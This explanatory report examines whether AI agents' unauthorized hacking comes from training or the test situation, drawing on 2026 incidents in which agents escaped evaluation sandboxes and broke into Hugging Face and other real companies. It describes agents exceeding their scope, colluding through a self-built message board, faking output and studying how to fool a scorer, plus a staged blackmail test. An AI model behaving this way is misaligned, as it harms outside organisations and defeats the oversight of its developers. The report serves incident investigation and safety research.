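# Can outsiders tell whether an AI agent's harmful behavior was trained or emergent?

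## What would it mean for a model's hacking to be trained or emergent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, reading files and browsing the web, in pursuit of a goal that a person has set. Agents sometimes break into computer systems without authorization, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After such an incident, people ask whether the developer trained the model to behave that way or whether the behavior was "emergent", meaning roughly that it arose without anyone aiming at it. There are at least four common explanations, and all of them can be true of the same intrusion. Telling them apart requires first understanding how developers make an agent.

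### From text to agent

The model in an AI agent is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn input text into output text. An algorithm adjusts the weights during training, and nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this training.

In pretraining, the model predicts enormous amounts of text piece by piece, and the algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant.

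Everything after that is post-training. One part is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers, or complete records of tasks done well, and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and the algorithm changes the weights so that highly scored attempts become more likely. Developers call a task, its tools and its scorer together an "environment", and one complete attempt a "rollout". When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, they call the rewards verifiable, though the program checks only what its designers built it to check.

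The harness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding, comes last. It is the software, instructions and tools that turn a model into an agent. It can change the model's behavior a great deal without changing its weights.

Hacking enters this process through ordinary security education. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a practice system with a known kind of weakness hides a secret string, the flag, and producing the flag proves that someone got in. A program can check the flag, so a CTF is easy to turn into an RL environment. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small open model this way on code-breaking puzzles. Their scorer gave 1.0 point for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a well-formed request to a tool and 0.1 for an answer in the right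 format, so an attempt could earn 0.8 points without solving the puzzle. On harder puzzles, where correct flags were rare, the models collected these partial points instead of solving the puzzles, so the researchers kept to easy puzzles and added penalties for invented output. Over about 250 training steps, the share of attempts that solved the puzzle rose from 10% to 30%.

Models can also learn to hack by imitation. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 658 CTF environments, had two existing models attempt them, and fine-tuned other models on 486 records of successful attempts.

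A model can also learn about hacking from a security corpus, which is training text about computer security. Much of this text is public. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) starts from 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, including their dead ends. *MiST* (2026) draws on vulnerability databases and security reports, and its training data include about 234,000 paraphrases of security text. Reading is hard to separate from practice here, since a detailed write-up is close to a demonstration. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that researchers use the same public challenges and write-ups for training and evaluation, so when a finished model captures a flag in a test, the result may reflect memory as much as skill.

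### Able to hack, inclined to hack

To judge whether a model will attack something it should leave alone, we need to separate its capability, what it can do when it tries, from its propensity, how often it does something of its own accord in a given kind of situation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly distinguishes capabilities, which show under ideal conditions, from propensities, which show in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats propensity as a matter of both how often and why a system uses a capability.

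The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in testing theory, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so the researchers multiply two such curves:

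P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. (A scales the peak to 1.) An agent used to probe a company's own servers is an example. It fails at the job if it is too reluctant to attack, and it goes on to attack other companies' servers if it is too willing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the formula on milder traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so their results are not direct evidence about hacking. They found that capability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either alone.

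A high CTF score is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do outside a CTF. It also follows that an explanation of an unauthorized intrusion must account for both the agent's skill and its inclination to intrude, which may have different origins.

### Four explanations that do not compete

The most direct explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded the model for hacking or breaking rules, so it now does so more often. The developer may have wanted the model to hack as part of an exercise, or may have designed a task so badly that a forbidden workaround earned full marks. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

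Badly checked tasks seem to be common. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 CTF tasks. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came with evidence that the agent had carried out an attack. In other cases the agent had, for example, read an exposed flag or recalled one from training. They also note that CTF-Dojo accepts a record into its training data if the flag is correct, without checking how the agent got it. Their own figures come from tests, however, so they show that training could reward shortcuts, but not how much any company's model has learned from this.

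Another explanation is that the model imitates text it was trained on. That text includes thousands of accounts of break-ins, and the model continues the pattern when its situation resembles one of them, even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

Hacking can also come from generalization, when a model applies something it learned in one setting to another. A model might be rewarded only on ordinary programming tasks, where it succeeds by getting past every obstacle, and then treat an access restriction as one more obstacle. A search of its training data would then find no examples of hacking.

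Finally, the situation (the prompt, the tools, or the task itself) may have brought out the behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate bad behavior in models, collects ten cases in which alarming conduct turned out to have a fairly benign explanation. In one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a staged test. The rate fell to 18% when researchers deleted one sentence, which told the model to reflect on what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. But the model still sometimes blackmailed people without that sentence, and the sentence had its effect only because training had produced a model that responds to it in that way.

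All four explanations can be true of one intrusion because each accounts for a different part of it. The model learns the technique from write-ups and becomes reliable at it through CTF practice. Badly built programming tasks teach it to push past restrictions. Then someone assigns it a task with no legitimate solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that this happened to many of the agents in the Hugging Face case. If any one of the four had been missing, the intrusion might not have happened.

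### The senses of "emergent"

People use the word "emergent" in at least three ways. In the best-known definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend. A common example is three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Later researchers argued that some of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth curves when partial answers earn credit, but others doubt that this explains every case.

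"Emergent" also describes anything a model can do without explicit training for it, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. After an incident, the word often means only that the developer did not intend the result.

A behavior can be emergent in one sense and trained in another. If a broken task rewards a model for a workaround, the resulting habit is unintended but rewarded. If a developer adds a security corpus in the hope of making a model better at hacking, the model may gain a skill that is intended but unrewarded. Hacking skill could also appear suddenly in the largest of a family of models that all trained on capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), which would make it intended, rewarded and sudden. So a behavior can be said to have "emerged" even if the developer rewarded it thousands of times.

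*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) favors avoiding the word "emergent" in most discussions of language models. In physics, the paper notes, the word applies to things like the electrical properties of quartz, which no process of design or learning aimed at. Language models are trained systems that absorb structure from a complex environment, and the paper treats "learning", "inference" and "compression" as adequate terms for most of what they do. Investigators also have good reason to keep "emergent" only in a narrow sense, for behavior that nothing in training directly rewarded or demonstrated, though such behavior is still a product of training.

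### Asking what would have removed it

All of a model's behavior depends on both its training and the situation it is in. A network with random weights would not hack anything, so the answer to "did training cause this?" is always yes. A counterfactual question is more informative: which change to the training or the conditions would have removed the behavior or made it rarer?

The direct way to find out is ablation, in which the developer repeats training without a suspected ingredient and checks whether the behavior disappears. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for such experiments in serious cases. But ablation can mislead when more than one cause is enough to produce the behavior. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving training examples more or less weight, are meant to provide a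 similar answer without retraining.

Here is an invented case. A developer has trained an agent on CTF environments and also on a batch of badly built tasks that reward workarounds. In a fixed test the agent breaks into a neighboring server in 40 of 100 runs. The developer retrains it with every combination of the two ingredients:

| Left in training | Break-ins per 100 runs |
|---|---|
| CTF environments and badly built tasks | 40 |
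| Badly built tasks only | 40 |
| CTF environments only | 40 |
| Neither | 0 |

If one investigator removes only the CTF environments and another removes only the badly built tasks, each sees no change and rules out what they removed. Both experiments are sound, but together they leave all 40 break-ins unexplained.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and the same rule corrects the division of credit here. One removes the ingredients one after another, in every possible order, records how far the behavior drops at each removal, and averages the drops for each ingredient. If the CTF environments go first, removing them doesn't reduce the behavior, and removing the badly built tasks then reduces it by 40. In the opposite order, the numbers swap. The average for each ingredient is ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 = 20, so each gets half the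 credit.

The Shapley value can give the same shares in cases that need different repairs. In the original case, the developer must remove both ingredients to stop the break-ins. If the break-ins had instead required both ingredients together, removing either one would be enough, yet each would still get 20. The whole table is therefore more useful than the shares for choosing a repair, but filling it in for ten suspected ingredients would take 1,024 training runs, one for each combination.

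The shares also depend on which causes are counted. Suppose the break-ins in the original case occur only when the assigned task is impossible. If that condition is counted as a third cause, it gets two thirds of the credit, and the CTF environments and the badly built tasks get one sixth each, even though the agent hasn't changed. So any claim that the test conditions or the training were "mostly" responsible depends on a choice about what to count.

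### What depends on the answer, and who is asking

The most practical reason to identify the cause is that the right fix depends on it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. A filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way around it. The fix for hacking also depends on the cause. An impossible task calls for better tests, while a faulty scorer calls for repaired environments and new training. If two causes are each sufficient to produce the hacking, fixing only one will bring no improvement.

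The same distinction affects who is to blame. A company that rewarded a model for workarounds is in a different position from a customer whose prompt encouraged them. Blame depends on both how much each contributed to the behavior and what each could have foreseen.

The answer also affects what to expect from models that have not misbehaved yet. CTF-Dojo and *Cyber-Zero* took write-ups from the same public website. If training on such text were enough to produce unauthorized hacking, we would expect to see it in models from any developer that does so. Other companies' models may be free of the behavior if it came from one company's faulty environments. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions. That number alone is not enough to infer a shared cause, because companies can make the same mistakes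 independently.

How much of this outsiders can establish depends on who they are. A member of the public has little beyond the published accounts. Working from OpenAI's public timeline, Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, guessed that reinforcement learning on security tasks was the key to the Hugging Face attack, but said he knew little about how such training works in practice. Public incident databases would not have helped him much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting to them is voluntary and that they usually lack the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts.

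A researcher who pays for access to a model can run it hundreds of times with different prompts. This tests how the situation affects the model's behavior without changing its training. If the developer has published the weights, the researcher can also inspect them and train the model further, but the training data usually stay private.

Investigators working on the developer's premises have the most access of any outsiders. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far more than outsiders normally get. The scope of their investigation excluded the earlier incidents during training, which bear most directly on whether reward caused the behavior.

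## What happened in the 2026 hacking incidents, and how much did the test conditions explain?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a security test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to capture a flag by exploiting that weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running several models, on these tasks to measure how good the models were at hacking. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could all install software from the same internal package server, and agents escaped through that server.

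### The intrusion and who noticed it

On July 8, agents found a route through the package server to the internet and began using the server as a message board. On July 10, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used credentials like these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

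Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not look at what the agents were doing until July 19, when an alarm in the company's research systems prompted them to. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

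OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw it had found, and resumed testing on July 7, one day before the agents found another way through. OpenAI did not see what was happening even though it had all the logs, which is a reason to expect less from anyone working with fewer records.

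About 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI first explained the agents' behavior as an attempt to get the test answers. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

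METR and Redwood Research came to a different view after studying the agents' transcripts and messages. About 1,200 agents used the message board. Within hours of setting it up, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a second check would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They then spent much of their joint effort learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of finding more information about the scorer there.

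OpenAI had never implemented the second check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had on July 8.

To put numbers on the motives, METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
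| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labeler had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The first public account was therefore more incomplete than wrong. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so the two investigations do not fully agree. METR's figures also warrant some caution. Its staff had no time to check the labels in detail, and the labeler was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The staff found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

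The distinction matters because the two motives suggest different origins for the behavior. Looking up an answer is a fairly ordinary shortcut. Spending days studying how a grader works is more like what we would expect from a model that learned in training to pursue its score. At least 96 of the transcripts contain command output that agents had faked, mostly in small tests. The agents' stated reason for this research was almost always to deceive the automated scorer rather than human readers. But an agent could also arrive at this plan by reading the ExploitGym paper and reasoning from it, without any special habit from training.

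Pursuit of a high score does not explain everything either. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help others. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, considered what it would lose and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain settings. That might explain this behavior, but finding out was outside METR's remit.

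Confusion about the rules is a less plausible explanation. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended weakness. In the sample of transcripts that METR searched for such confusion, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and METR found none that had decided the attack was part of it. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

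### Impossible tasks, long runs and missing safeguards

That agent gave two reasons to go on, and both of them were features of its situation. The evidence that impossible tasks mattered is strong. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Task for task, that makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one:

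(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of this effect probably comes from time. An agent that solves its task stops, while an agent with an impossible task can continue until its budget runs out, which gives it more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part, but this doesn't show that long runs make an agent more willing to break rules. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work. Its chance of having found the board after n hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% after one hour, about 10% after ten hours and about 38% after two days. Participation would rise steeply with effort even if the agent's inclinations never changed. OpenAI also reports that agents often turned to more forbidden methods as they went on, which would point to a real change in inclination, but its published figures do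 not separate such a change from the effect of having more time.

An impossible task was also far from enough to cause the behavior. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over at least 20,000 agents, more than 4,000 of them had a task that no model has solved. Only about 1,200 agents ever used the main board.

Other agents strongly influenced those that joined the attack. METR counted 533 agents that were active when the attack began and had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. This influence is hard to call a test condition in the same sense as an impossible task, because the agents, not OpenAI, built the board, and agents had built similar ones during training since May.

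OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards, which is normal when a developer wants to measure the most that a model can do. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous security work in its public products. METR thinks the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Their absence explains why nothing stopped the attack, but it explains much less about why the agents attempted it, because switching off a classifier doesn't change what the model itself tends to do.

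The harness and its instructions can change what the model tries to do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran in OpenAI's production harness with the instructions given to its customers' agents. The instructions in the research setting are shorter and more generic.

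A hundredfold is a very large effect, and I would expect some of it to survive closer study.

But OpenAI writes that the rate "can" drop this far, and doesn't give the starting rate or name the model it tested. By late July it had locked away the internal model behind most of the attack, so the result may not apply to that model. Even if it does, a hundredfold reduction would leave 7 of the 700 attackers. In July, single agents made the key discoveries and the others copied them from the board, so a handful of attackers might have been enough to do serious damage.

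### Claude models that expected a simulation

Anthropic's incidents at first seemed a clearer case of bad test conditions. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents in six runs. All three happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

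In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company whose name matched a real company's web address. The model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the remaining run, an internal research model's target had gone offline. The model scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into a real company's systems, then stopped once it recognized that they were real.

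Anthropic judged these events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. That judgment had a reasonable basis, since security exercises often contain realistic details, and a model told that everything around it is simulated can be partly excused for treating a real company as part of the exercise.

Anthropic has since revised that judgment. It found a fourth incident, from January, that its original search had missed, and then a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. More importantly, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had said. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its own run one at a time, without the surrounding context, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, it had clearly interpreted the evidence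 that way in about 1% of cases. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

To find out which conditions mattered, Anthropic went back to chosen points in the transcripts, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times from there:

| Model | Edit | What happened |
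|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before its next action | It stopped in 90% of reruns, against 0% without a reminder |
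| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Permission to quit if the test had broken, given when its target went offline | It quit in every rerun within four turns |

The first of these results counts against the idea that Mythos 5 was simply mistaken. When it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the hints led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The results for permission to quit support the situational explanation much more strongly, since a sentence or two in the instructions might have prevented that break-in altogether. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

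Anthropic acknowledges that the reruns begin partway through a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, so a model may continue partly because it has already started. The reruns also show that a single run is weak evidence. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

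The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a further incident involving Mythos 5 in its own cyber testing. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. Anthropic's original count of 6 runs in 141,006 comes to about 0.004%, nearly 2,000 times lower. This gap doesn't measure how much more provocative the institute's conditions were, because the two rates cover different situations and different behavior. Anthropic's total covers many different tests, including runs in which a model may never have encountered an open connection or had any reason to use one. Anthropic also counted only break-ins at real organizations, while the institute counted unsanctioned actions, which can be much less serious.

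### Conditions matter, and so does the model that meets them

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages between agents. The list is sensible, but the last two items are at least partly products of training, not just test conditions, because OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

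The same problem affects the hundredfold drop. OpenAI kept the model fixed, switched from the research harness to the production one, and found a very large difference in how often the model attacked systems outside its task. That is good evidence that the situation matters, but no evidence that training doesn't, because measuring the effect of training would require comparing differently trained models in the same situation. Both effects can be large at once. A model might attack in half of all runs under one set of instructions and almost never under another, while a differently trained model almost never attacks under either.

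Anthropic has run a test close to the missing comparison. It simulated the Mythos 5 incident, a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The task was the same, so the difference has to come from the models. It is less certain how far this carries over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

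The Hugging Face data allow a much rougher comparison of the same kind. METR received transcripts from agents that had come into contact with the main message board, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If about 95% of the 700 attackers ran the internal model, about 6 in 10 of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 3 in 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These numbers are approximate, and the two groups may have had different tasks and budgets, so the gap could shrink or grow with better data. But the gap suggests that the choice of model made a difference even among agents that had found the board.

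Neither comparison shows which difference between the models mattered. Models can differ in their pretraining text, their size and every stage of their post-training, any of which could affect behavior. Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. But OpenAI reviewed its own training runs and found that related behavior had earned rewards.

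The production instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, but like the sentence in the Claude Opus 4.1 blackmail test, they work only on a model that training has made responsive to them. ExploitGym's instructions also set a limit, by requiring agents to use the intended weakness, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around it. An explanation based only on the prompt's wording leaves out why the production restriction worked and ExploitGym's did not. The production instructions may be more explicit about harm to outsiders, or an impossible task may override a restriction that the model would otherwise respect.

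Researchers could test these possibilities by giving the internal model only solvable tasks, or by telling it that it may quit without penalty, as Anthropic did with its own research model, and counting how often it still leaves the sandbox. METR could not do this because it had no way to run the model. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers no longer had access to it either.

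## Can a model become good at hacking without being trained to hack?

An agent that breaks into a company's servers needs the skill to do so, whatever made it willing. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

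The biggest change was in writing exploits, which are pieces of code that use a weakness in a program to gain some control over it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. People might suspect from such a large increase that Anthropic trained the model to write exploits, and the April statement rules out less than it may seem to.

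### Reading, practice and the word "explicitly"

Mythos Preview was probably trained on a lot of text about hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. That mix almost certainly includes vulnerability reports and write-ups from hacking competitions. Anthropic filtered the data, but the description doesn't specify what the filters removed.

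Practice is harder to classify. In a coding environment, a model may have to find the error that makes a program crash and then repair it, and finding the error is also the first half of writing an exploit. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, while avoiding work that clearly favors attackers. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them. If Mythos Preview's training included similar defensive tasks, they would be a fairly direct route to its offensive skill, and the April statement could still be true.

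"Explicitly" could mean that no team at Anthropic had hacking as its goal, or that no task in training rewarded the model for an exploit. The wording fits both, but the second claim is much stronger. The qualification is also easily dropped. A news summary, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all.

Anthropic has gone further with two other models. In the launch announcement for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Willison, the company wrote that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. Both models can still hack to some degree. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives scores for CyScenarioBench, in which an agent must carry out a simulated attack from beginning to end. Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview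 and 36.7% for the later Mythos 5. This is the best public evidence that a model can become fairly good at hacking without practicing it. It depends on Anthropic's statement being true and on what the company counts as "cyber tasks". The statement also doesn't rule out any amount of security text in the pretraining data.

Even the developer seems to be partly guessing about the cause. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, any hacking skill "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training". Anthropic knows which tasks it chose, but it would need ablations to find out which of them produced the skill, and "likely" suggests that it inferred the cause without running them.

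### Experiments on smaller models

Li, W and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feyospace-v1* that coding-oriented training does not reliably carry over to capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which suggests that coding practice is not always enough to produce hacking skill. They compared two models that other groups had made by further training the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The original model solved 19.68% of NYU CTF Bench, a collection of competition challenges. One group's model, Nex-N2-mini, solved only 4.79%, while the other group's, Ornith 1.5, solved 23.40%.

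The drop is better evidence than the rise. The percentages fit a test of 188 tasks, in which case the starting model solved 37, Nex-N2-mini 9 and Ornith 44. A gain of seven tasks might disappear in a second run, but a loss of 28 is too large to be luck. But Nex-N2-mini may have struggled with the tools rather than lost security knowledge. All three models worked in the same harness, and training a model on one set of tools can make it worse at using another. The two groups' training recipes may also have differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference changed the scores.

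Li and colleagues also trained three open-weight models of their own choosing. They used imitation only, on 164,269 records of successful work, about 83% of which came from security and hardware tasks. They then tested the models on CyberGym, where an agent must write an input that triggers a known flaw in real software:

| Starting model | CyberGym before | CyberGym after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75% | 51.29% |
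| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07% | 50.07% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51% | 63.24% |

Security training clearly improves performance, at least on tasks that resemble the training. The first model improved much less on NYU CTF Bench, from 21.28% to 28.19%, perhaps because the team had far fewer CTF environments than ones built from public vulnerability records. Some of the improvement may also come from recovering old skills rather than learning new ones, since the team's methods included a step to restore abilities that earlier model merging had weakened.

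But the most useful comparison for an outside investigator is between rows. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher before this training than either of the other models did after it. Someone who saw only the scores 54.51%, 51.29% and 50.07% would have no way to pick out the two models that had just imitated tens of thousands of security tasks. (Qwen3.8-27B's developer may have included security tasks of its own, which the score doesn't reveal either.)

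Full exploits were harder to teach. Li and colleagues trained another model on their exploit records alone and tested it on ExploitBench, which checks for 16 abilities on the way to complete control of a target. The model's coverage of those abilities rose from 12.96% to 19.05%, but it never reached complete control. This somewhat supports Anthropic's view that general ability matters a lot for exploitation, because exploit training alone improved a weaker model only a little.

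An experiment with reinforcement learning had similarly mixed results. For *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) built tasks that each hide a flag using one feature of a Unix-like operating system, such as the date on a file. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for 40 batches of 64 attempts. By default, each flag earned 15 points, minus one point for each turn and another for each wrong submission. One version was trained with reinforcement learning alone. Another first imitated 492 successful records from a different model, which the researchers intended only as practice with the output format.

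They then tested both versions on 15 hiding techniques that they had kept out of training, with 15 trials of each, and on an outside benchmark of 100 competition tasks called InterCode-CTF:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | New techniques (225 trials) | InterCode-CTF (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 solved (11.6%) | 23 solved |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62 solved (27.6%) | 32 solved |
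| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98 solved (43.6%) | 23 solved |

The version that improved most on the new techniques did not improve overall on the outside benchmark, although it solved a somewhat different set of tasks. Bradway and colleagues trained each version only once, so the other version's gain of nine tasks could be partly luck. Even so, a model can evidently learn a great deal from practicing CTF-style tasks without scoring higher on a standard CTF benchmark. An ordinary score is therefore weak evidence that a model never had such practice.

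It is also debatable whether this was training to hack. Bradway and colleagues present their tasks as a way to teach "Unix competence", the ordinary skill of using an operating system's own tools, and they chose the CTF format because it can be scored automatically. A developer could use such tasks and sincerely describe them as general computer training. But the researchers also write that the collection is useful for offensive security training and already used for it, which is why they have withheld it.

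The corresponding ablation for reading would remove security text from the pretraining data. A large drop in hacking skill would mean that reading contributed a lot, but a small drop would be hard to interpret, because documents that aren't about security also contain security knowledge. Li and colleagues searched 428,000 changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and their AI reviewers judged 38,519 of them, or 9%, to be security-relevant fixes. A filter that removes vulnerability reports and competition write-ups would leave these fixes in place. Removing them too would take away some of the best examples of careful programming, so a model could get worse at hacking simply because it had become a worse programmer.

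### What test scores reveal about training

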